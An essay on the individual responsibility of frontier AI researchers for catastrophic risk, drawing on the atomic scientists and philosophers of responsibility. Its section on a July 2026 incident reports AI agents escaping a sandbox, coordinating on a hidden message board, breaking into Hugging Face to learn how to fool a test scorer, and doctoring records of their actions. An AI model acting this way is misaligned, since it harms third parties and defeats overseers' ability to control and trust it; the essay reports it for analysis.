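# The individual responsibility of AI researchers and engineers for catastrophic risk

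## The people who build frontier AI and what responsibility means

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some of their employees believe that the systems they build carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, including the permanent loss of human control over AI. Their individual responsibility is what each of them owes everyone else as a result. Physicists faced a similar question over the atomic bomb, as did engineers over the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX.

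In AI, the question reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned, warning that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, and he put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Samuel Marks, another team leader at the company, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

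Hubinger narrowed the claim in a follow-up, which the Hindustan Times reproduces in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He considers the risk from present models low. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and he thinks it is arriving faster than Anthropic had expected.

Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate and not a company forecast, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) cautions, and nobody can measure the frequency of something that has never happened. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The 25% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in 2025 is not directly comparable because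 it was for things going "really, really badly", a broader outcome than extinction.

AI experts surveyed as a group give far lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI experts. They estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is much less severe than extinction. If AI progress stays slow until 2030, the median expert's estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical work, the estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%. The rapid case is the fair comparison with Hubinger because he fears superintelligence. Even in that case, his figure for extinction by about 2036 is at least twice the panel's figure for a lesser disaster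 by 2050.

Other people reject the extinction scenario more or less outright. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus complains in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that he has never seen anyone explain carefully how a superintelligent machine with bad motives would kill every human. The people who build AI also disagree about the risk. The BBC interviewed people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. According to Mesazhi's Albanian account of the interviews, *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, some of them answer the warnings with "Lol". Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, objected that there is no real evidence that models must end up pursuing goals that lead to human deaths.

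Marcus thinks Coxon is a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe but a poor authority on whether they are right. Those beliefs matter a lot ethically, because someone who thinks their work has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity has something to answer for whether or not the estimate is sound. The low estimates do not remove this responsibility either, since they still imply expected death tolls that would be taken seriously at a chemical plant. A 0.08% chance of losing a tenth of about 8.2 billion people is an expected toll of more than 600,000, and a 1% chance of the same loss is about eight million.

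### Who does what, and who can stop it

Building a frontier model takes several groups of people. Pre-training researchers, of whom Coxon was one, design the first and largest stage, in which a neural network learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. Reinforcement learning researchers then set the model tasks, score its attempts and adjust it towards whatever scored well. This stage produces much of a model's skill as an agent (a program that uses tools and works towards a goal with little supervision). Infrastructure engineers keep the computing clusters running and build the sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain a model during training and tests. Safety researchers such as Hubinger study how to make models behave as intended and how to notice when they do not. Evaluators test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking. Managers, up to the chief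 executive and the board, decide the budget, the schedule and the release.

Almost any of these people can slow work down, and an engineer with the right permissions can kill a running job, but that doesn't mean they are entitled to. Staff on call can halt a test that looks dangerous, but the top of the organisation decides whether to train the next model or release the one it has. The public documents are consistent with this, though they leave out a good deal. In the log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk, Anthropic (2026) notes that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. This is a permission the company has given itself, which is much weaker than a duty, and it does not belong to any individual researcher.

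Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a say in who sits on its board. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but the April changes did not give it the power to halt a training run. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to a designated officer, and the company widened its reporting channels in early 2026. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee on its board, which review serious risks.

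Senior leaders have the authority to stop the work, but the more junior staff who read the logs are most likely to notice a problem.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 strained that arrangement. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. To see their full ability, the company had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It had also given the sandbox no direct internet access. According to a statement that OpenAI (2026) issued on 21 July and later updated, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the sandbox with code packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an attack that peaked between 11 and 13 July.

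At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups, studied the transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI first thought the agents wanted the test answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already forge answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't learn until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

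OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs. In May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the board, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed.

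None of this resembles extinction. The agents were trying to get a high test score, Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and nobody was physically hurt. A sceptic like Marcus can accept all of this without changing his view. But a company's systems acted inside another firm's servers for days, without their makers' knowledge and against their wishes. Loss of control in this limited sense has now happened, and anyone who trains such systems has to take that into account.

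### Kinds of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" has several meanings, and the intrusion helps to keep them apart.

Causal responsibility is the weakest kind. A person has it when something they did helped cause the outcome, and it implies no criticism. Whoever set up the package software helped cause the escape, and so did whoever designed the rewards. A train driver who hits a car that has illegally crossed the line also helps cause the resulting death, but people don't blame the driver for it.

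Moral responsibility also means that the outcome reflects on the person, so it makes sense to discuss praise or blame. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), the philosopher Sander Beckers holds that a person must be responsible for an outcome to deserve blame for it, but that blame also depends on how bad the outcome was, what the alternative would have been and what the person would have had to give up to act otherwise. The last factor applies directly to AI researchers, who may have to give up a career to act otherwise.

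Role responsibility comes with a position. A ship's captain answers for everything that happens on board, including things the captain did not cause. The staff on call on 27 June had this kind of responsibility for judging the alert, and OpenAI's chief executive has it for the whole company.

Legal responsibility, or liability, exists where a court or regulator can punish someone or order them to pay compensation. The law may be harsher or milder than morality. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the intrusion, and attorneys general of other states asked the company to preserve documents.

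Responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame for what has happened, which raises questions such as whether somebody should have stopped the evaluation in June. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent what might happen, such as an escape during the next training run. A person can have either without the other. An engineer who joined OpenAI in August bears no blame for what happened in July, but has the same duty as everyone else on the team to keep the next model inside its sandbox.

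Backward-looking responsibility, or blame for harm already done, hardly applies to extinction because nobody would be left to assign blame. People can still blame each other beforehand for taking the risk, much as we blame a drunk driver who gets home safely. But responsibility for extinction risk consists mostly of forward-looking duties to prevent it.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for an outcome only if they helped cause it, had control over what they did, and knew, or were in a position to know, what it might lead to. The last two conditions are hard to apply to an AI catastrophe.

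The first question is how much control a person had. A pre-training researcher controls their own experiments and perhaps a few design choices, but not the release, what the reinforcement learning team does with the model, or what a rival company does. Because so many people contribute, it is hard to attribute a catastrophe to one person's decision. A difficulty peculiar to AI is that nobody controls an escaped system when the harm occurs. The usual answer is to trace responsibility back to a time when someone did have control. A driver too drunk to steer had control when they began drinking, and the people who weakened the models' refusals or let the June evaluation run on had control when they did so. This works well for what happened in July, but less well for a disaster that grows out of thousands of small choices over ten years, most of them reasonable when people made them.

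Responsibility also depends on knowledge, which is limited in a different way. OpenAI's staff did not know for a week what their agents had done, and the agents had put considerable effort into doctoring the records of their own actions. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from nearly zero to 10% or more. People can still deserve blame for a catastrophe if they knew it might happen but not how. Someone who has publicly put the chance at over 10% cannot claim to have been unaware of the risk.

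If blame depends only on what people actually believe, a researcher who worries about catastrophic risk carries more blame than a colleague who laughs it off. It is fairer to ask what each of them should have been able to foresee, which leaves the dismissive colleague with a duty to look at the evidence.

There is also disagreement over what a person with this knowledge must do to avoid responsibility, and Beckers sets out the competing accounts. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees ask whether people could have lowered the probability that their own action causes the harm. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner ask whether people could have lowered the probability of the harm itself. If a researcher believes that the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether they stay or leave, staying passes the second test but fails the first, because leaving would at least remove their own work from the causes.

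Beckers combines the tests and ranks them. People should first lower the chance of the harm, and only if their choice makes no difference to that should they lower the chance of having caused it. On this ranking, a safety researcher whose presence cuts the risk from 10% to 9.9% is right to stay, and one whose presence changes nothing is right to leave. The colleague who left Anthropic and the one who stayed disagreed about much the same thing. The answer depends heavily on what researchers believe about their own influence, which is hard to check, and people like to believe they have some.

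An AI researcher or engineer who takes catastrophic risk seriously can object inside the company, refuse a particular task, sign an open letter or pledge, warn the public, resign, or accept legal liability. Continuing to work in silence is also a choice. Some people think individual conscience is a real safeguard, because insiders see the danger first and companies cannot build frontier AI without them. Others think it is a distraction that shifts the duties of companies and states onto employees who can stop very little.

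## How the atomic scientists acted on their responsibility, 1939 to 1995

The physicists who built the atomic bomb tried almost every option that AI researchers now have. They withheld results, protested inside the project, quit, lobbied Congress and appealed to the public. Some tried several of these in turn, and their letters, cables and memoirs show roughly what each attempt achieved.

### Withholding results

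Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began to worry about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to make one. In the early 1930s he realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two more, the result could be a self-sustaining chain reaction. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on the participants' papers, Britain's leading physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They also thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind.

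In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a chain reaction he thought would probably never happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

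By mid-March the Columbia group and a Paris team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie had each found that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. On 15 March German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority view and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Szilard's circle then cabled Paris a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing and the cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington backed the plan, as did the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, with doubts.

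Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he feared that if others published first his team would lose the money it needed for work on nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. An American press release had also led the Paris team to believe that the Washington group had already announced the key result, when that group had seen only a harmless side effect. Szilard explained this by cable, but Joliot-Curie replied that his opinion was "to publish now". His team's next paper, published on 22 April 1939, estimated three to four neutrons per fission and prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments to uranium.

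Szilard continued to push for secrecy, and in February 1940 he held back his own paper on how to make a nuclear reactor work. That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, abandoned it and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

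The American government had told the physicists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary. In June 1940, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks the physicists had stopped American journals from publishing anything sensitive about fission.

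Physicists can therefore withhold dangerous results, and doing so probably mattered at least once. But they agreed to do it only when a war had frightened them, and they wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler; few were trying to prevent it from being built at all. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard himself wrote the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged the United States to start building one.

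### Leaving

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had the idea of an atomic bomb in February 1939. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he recalled that he first pushed the idea out of his mind, because he felt that making weapons of mass destruction was not a scientist's job, and then worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples. Because of that worry, he went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the American-led Manhattan Project designed the bomb during the war.

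Rotblat (1985) waited forty years to explain publicly, in *Leaving the bomb project*, why he had left. An extract reprinted as *Rotblat Account* contains much of the story. At dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies and dying in their thousands. Towards the end of the year it became clear that Germany had given up its own bomb project. The German project had been Rotblat's reason for being at Los Alamos, so he asked to leave.

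The chief of intelligence responded with a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had made up conversations, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The cover story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

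Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. The reason Rotblat heard most often for staying was curiosity. Scientists wanted to find out whether the theory was right, and to leave the debate over the bomb's use until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought that most were content to let other people decide how their work would be used. According to CERN Courier, Richard Feynman, who was at Los Alamos as a young physicist, told the BBC that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

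Rotblat was describing, from memory, colleagues he disagreed with, and he gave too little credit to one of their reasons. Someone who sincerely believed that the bomb would shorten the war had a moral case for staying. Rotblat's departure also had no visible effect on the project. In terms of the accounts that Beckers compares, he stopped contributing to the harm without making it less likely. The only way a single resignation might have done more was by making other people think, and the order to keep quiet prevented that.

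He moved into medical physics so that he could be sure his research would help people, and he spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. Even so, he wasn't certain that he would behave better in a similar war.

### Protest inside the project

The main internal protest came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose scientists had largely solved their part of the problem by 1945 and had time to think about what would happen next. On 11 June a committee under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, finished a secret report for the government. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) said they could not speak with authority on national policy, but felt a duty to speak because they were "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind did not know about. They wrote that earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for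 how others used their discoveries, but that nuclear power was too dangerous for that.

The Franck Report argued that an early surprise attack on Japan would be a mistake whether or not an international agreement to control nuclear weapons was possible. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed. The United States should instead demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, America could use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and of its own public. If no agreement was possible, an arms race would begin as soon as the world learned that the bomb worked, so America would gain by delaying that day while it built up its stockpile. The report also predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet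 Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later.

The government had a panel of four scientists to advise it on such questions: J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. On 16 June, the panel replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems. Both groups, writing five days apart, disclaimed expertise but gave advice on policy. The Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, agreed with the panel on 21 June, according to a history by the US Energy Department's information office, OSTI.

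The dispute still depends on whether a demonstration would have worked, which nobody can settle now. The Chicago scientists said more about the arms race than about how Japan would likely respond, while the panel was thinking mostly about Japan.

Szilard then tried to reach President Truman directly. In the 3 July version of his petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), he asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at the laboratory signed it. He softened it to win more support. The final *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, accepted that the United States might use the bomb if the Allies published their surrender terms in detail and Japan refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed it. They ranged from an assistant director of the laboratory to a technician, and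 eleven had "Junior" in their job titles.

*Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945) makes a stronger moral argument than the petition itself. Szilard wrote that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes and did not accept the excuse that protest would have been useless, even though Germans who protested risked their lives. He argued that the Chicago scientists risked only the displeasure of some of their superiors, and that their responsibility was greater because the public knew nothing about the bomb and only the scientists could take a stand. He was too optimistic about the risks. The archive page *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* documents that on 4 July, the date on the letter, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against him.

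Compton also arranged a secret poll. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America before Japanese representatives, then another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
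| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only 13% of the scientists polled opposed all military use during the war, but 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It could mean an explosion over open water or an attack on a naval base, so an official who wanted to bomb a city could find the result reassuring.

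None of this changed the decision to use the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the petition went from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who passed it to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, only in August. By then the order to bomb had gone out and Stimson was away, and his assistant filed the petition as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The army stopped people from circulating it at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium enrichment site in Tennessee, saying it revealed that a usable bomb existed. Many workers could not have signed it anyway because Groves had never let them know what they were making.

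The protesters had only a few weeks, and they had to send their objections through the man they were objecting to. The one group of scientists the government consulted had already taken the opposite position.

Some scientists suffered for signing Szilard's petition, and few signers were able to go on working on weapons after the war, though some had no wish to. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the National Archives, found lists in the same file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date their jobs ended. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which seems likely, although the lists do not prove it. Censors cut more than technical secrets from the Franck committee's report before it became public in 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered one blacked-out sentence, which expressed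 the fear that other nations would come to regard America as "a nascent Germany".

### Going public

The bombing of Hiroshima made the project public, and the scientists' influence grew quickly. In October 1945 the Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Groves supported it. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. Many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it, and they went to Washington and ran a lobbying and publicity campaign that the American Physical Society (APS) calls unprecedented.

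In November they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965) recounts how they told the public that America could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, that there was no defence against it and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. Congress dropped the May-Johnson bill in favour of a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act transferred authority over atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission.

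FAS's own account, *Our History*, calls the federation's role instrumental. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a more detached account from The President and the Bomb, also credits the scientists' movement with pressing the argument that defeated the first bill. This time the scientists could speak openly, they had months to do it, and a senator had an alternative bill ready. They had much less success with international control, which they wanted most. Negotiations at the United Nations stalled, and the new Act kept strict secrecy rules.

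In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the new Atomic Energy Commission on whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon with no obvious upper limit to its power. The members present unanimously advised against a crash programme. Most thought that America should never build such a weapon, because it could wipe out whole populations. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the country first to propose that all nations renounce it. Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, the advice deepened a split among scientists, some of whom thought that America had to have the weapon. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him.

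In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before he died. Its eleven signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asked scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. Rotblat signed it, as did Joliot-Curie, who had turned down Szilard's plan sixteen years earlier. The meeting took place in July 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. It was the first in a regular series of conferences where Soviet and Western scientists could talk privately and then report to their governments.

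Historians often credit the Pugwash conferences with helping to prepare the partial test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The evidence is probably strongest for the 1972 treaty. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that talks with American scientists helped to persuade Soviet leaders that missile defences would feed the arms race. It is hard to say how much the conferences mattered, because the governments had their own reasons to sign, including cost, public alarm over fallout and the scare of the Cuban missile crisis. Pugwash gave them a channel for communication and some shared technical understanding. Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize equally.

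Scientists also refused particular kinds of work. The mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to do missile research in the 1940s, and thousands of academics refused to work on missile defence in the 1980s. Hans Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and helped to design the hydrogen bomb after first opposing it. In August 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, he went further than refusing particular work and called on scientists in every country to stop developing and manufacturing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but the weapons laboratories continued their work.

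### Should scientists advise or decide?

In 1945, Oppenheimer held that scientists should give technical advice and leave decisions to the government. Edward Teller, the physicist who later led the push for the hydrogen bomb, told an interviewer that he would have circulated Szilard's petition at Los Alamos if Oppenheimer had not told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller's memory may not be reliable. *Martian Perspectives* (2012), another of Wellerstein's posts, points out that Teller sometimes claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing, and that his letters from the time do not support this.

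Teller's letter to Szilard is a better guide to the argument. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), he wrote that the accident of having invented the bomb should not give scientists a say in its use. That responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, who first needed to know the facts. There are good reasons to agree. The physicists were not elected, their knowledge of fission did not teach them how to end a war, and letting experts veto the decisions of elected leaders would create a different problem.

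But the people did not know the facts in July 1945, and would not learn them until the bomb had been dropped. Szilard's reply is that someone then has to speak for them. Teller also went on to lobby hard for the hydrogen bomb, which makes his modesty look selective. Oppenheimer followed his own rule more faithfully. He gave his advice on the hydrogen bomb through the official committee. His advice was rejected, and he was still punished for giving it.

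Rotblat believed that scientists must decide for themselves what their work is for, and late in life he proposed an oath to that effect for young scientists. This need not undermine democracy, because a scientist who leaves a weapons project does not stop the government from building the weapon. One can consistently believe that Truman had the right to decide about Hiroshima and that Rotblat had the right to leave the Manhattan Project. The two views conflict when many scientists refuse together, because their refusal then starts to work as a veto.

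Even people on Rotblat's side came to doubt how much scientists can do alone. Mian (2015) argues in *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* that the world now accepts the early scientists' warnings about nuclear weapons, but that disarmament still looks remote unless the public insists on it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Oppenheimer's rule that society should decide assumed a government that made the decisions and answered to voters. The frontier AI companies are private, so an employee who leaves the big decisions to those above them is usually leaving them to a chief executive, a board and investors. The rule makes more sense where a legislature has limited what the companies may do, because without such limits society isn't making the decisions.

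The danger from AI is also different. By 1945 the scientists building the bomb knew that it was meant to kill people, and identifiable officials chose the targets. An AI catastrophe might be an accident, and serious people doubt that one will happen at all. In this respect AI researchers are more like the physicists of early 1939. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely, Szilard thought that even a small chance justified precautions, and neither could prove his case in time to persuade the other. Szilard turned out to be right about fission, but alarmed scientists have been wrong in other cases.

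Rotblat also had an unusually clear reason to leave. He had joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb, and it had not built one. Many people who work on frontier AI say they do so to keep less careful rivals from getting there first, and there may always be another rival. Anyone who relies on this reason would do well to decide in advance what would make it no longer apply.

Szilard's claim that only insiders could speak depended on the public's total ignorance, but newspapers now report AI researchers' fears of extinction. Insiders still know details that the public doesn't, such as the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in, so their duty to disclose specific evidence seems stronger than their duty to repeat a general alarm.

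Competition among AI companies is harder to handle than competition among physicists was in 1939. Only two groups, in New York and Paris, were doing the decisive experiment, and one refusal was enough to end Szilard's pact to withhold results. AI has more competitors in more countries, with far more money at stake, so the staff of one company cannot secure an agreement alone. The French reaction to Szilard suggests that the most prominent people in each company have to ask for an agreement, because rivals will not believe the offer is serious otherwise.

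Rotblat was one of more than a hundred thousand people on the Manhattan Project, and his departure hardly affected it. Frontier AI companies are much smaller and compete fiercely for the best researchers, so losing one may set them back more, although a researcher who resigns and joins a competitor does not slow AI development. If AI systems come to do most of the research, companies will need their researchers less, and refusing to work will have much less effect.

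## How to work out one person's share of responsibility

Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project hardly delayed the atomic bomb, and most engineers who left a frontier AI company today would have similarly little effect on its next model. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Some measure a person's responsibility by what would have happened without them. Others think that knowingly taking part in a wrong counts against a person even if it would have happened anyway. An engineer trying to work out her own responsibility needs to consider both views, as well as how sharing it with a thousand colleagues affects her part.

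### The difference one person makes

The English philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known example in 1973. God and the Good Life's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would push the research along faster.

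Utilitarians, who judge an act by its total consequences, seem bound to tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates his two objections. The first is that utilitarians hold George as responsible for what the keener chemist would do as for what he does himself, which Williams called negative responsibility. The second is that they expect George to drop his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make that efficient, and nobody can keep their integrity while living like that.

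An obvious objection is that George's integrity does nothing for the people the weapons might kill, who would rather have a slow and reluctant chemist in the post. The objection is strong in the case as Williams wrote it, because he made the other candidate certain to take the job and certain to be worse. Someone with a real job offer usually knows neither.

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, challenged the excuse "someone else will do it" in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He pointed out that if it excuses a weapons researcher, it also excuses a hired killer, because somebody will always take the job. But he thought the excuse was surprisingly hard to refute. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help, because a full description of the researcher's choice includes the fact that an equally good scientist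 would step in. If everyone in that position accepted the job, the result would be the same as if one person did.

Glover found better answers in the side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something useful to do instead, which whoever takes the job might not have done. Refusing on principle can make the field slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist could instead take the job and work as slowly as possible without getting fired, but Glover warned that people who have to lie constantly at work find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. He admitted that the side effects do not always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have little reason to refuse, whereas Bertrand Russell's refusal would have mattered a great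 deal.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI engineer supplies 0.1% of a laboratory's yearly progress. She leaves, and after three months the laboratory replaces her with someone 90% as good. It loses 0.025% of a year's progress while the job is vacant and another 0.0075% over the next nine months because her replacement is less productive. Her departure therefore sets the laboratory back by about 0.03% of a year, or roughly three hours. In each later year the loss is less than an hour.

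The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Who leaves | Share of yearly progress | Time to replace | Quality of replacement | Loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 0.1% | 3 months | 90% | about 3 hours |
| A star researcher | 2% | 6 months | 50% | about 5.5 days |
| A tenth of the staff, together | 10% | 9 months | 70% | about 30 days |

The last row assumes that a company has more trouble finding a hundred good people than finding one. If the laboratory has a thousand staff like our engineer and a hundred of them leave together, it loses about seven hours for each person who leaves, more than twice what it would lose if she left alone.

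Competition offsets large delays more than small ones. If the leading company loses 30 days and its nearest rival is two weeks behind, the world gets the next dangerous model only two weeks later. A delay of three hours is too short for the rival to catch up, so the model arrives the full three hours later. If the company is already behind the leader, slowing it down does not postpone the first dangerous model, though it may ease some of the pressure on the leader. An engineer who leaves for a rival speeds up that rival, which can cancel the delay.

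### Why three hours might matter

A delay of three hours may matter even if it seems too short to affect anyone. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that it is usually a mistake to dismiss small contributions as making no difference. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Of every 25 customers, 24 have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise and kill, and one causes an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know which one they are has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so on average their purchase causes one death.

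An AI company might similarly start large training runs only at the beginning of each quarter. A three-hour delay in preparing a run would nearly always have no effect on its start date. About one time in 720, though, it would make the company miss the date and wait 90 days, so the average delay would still be three hours.

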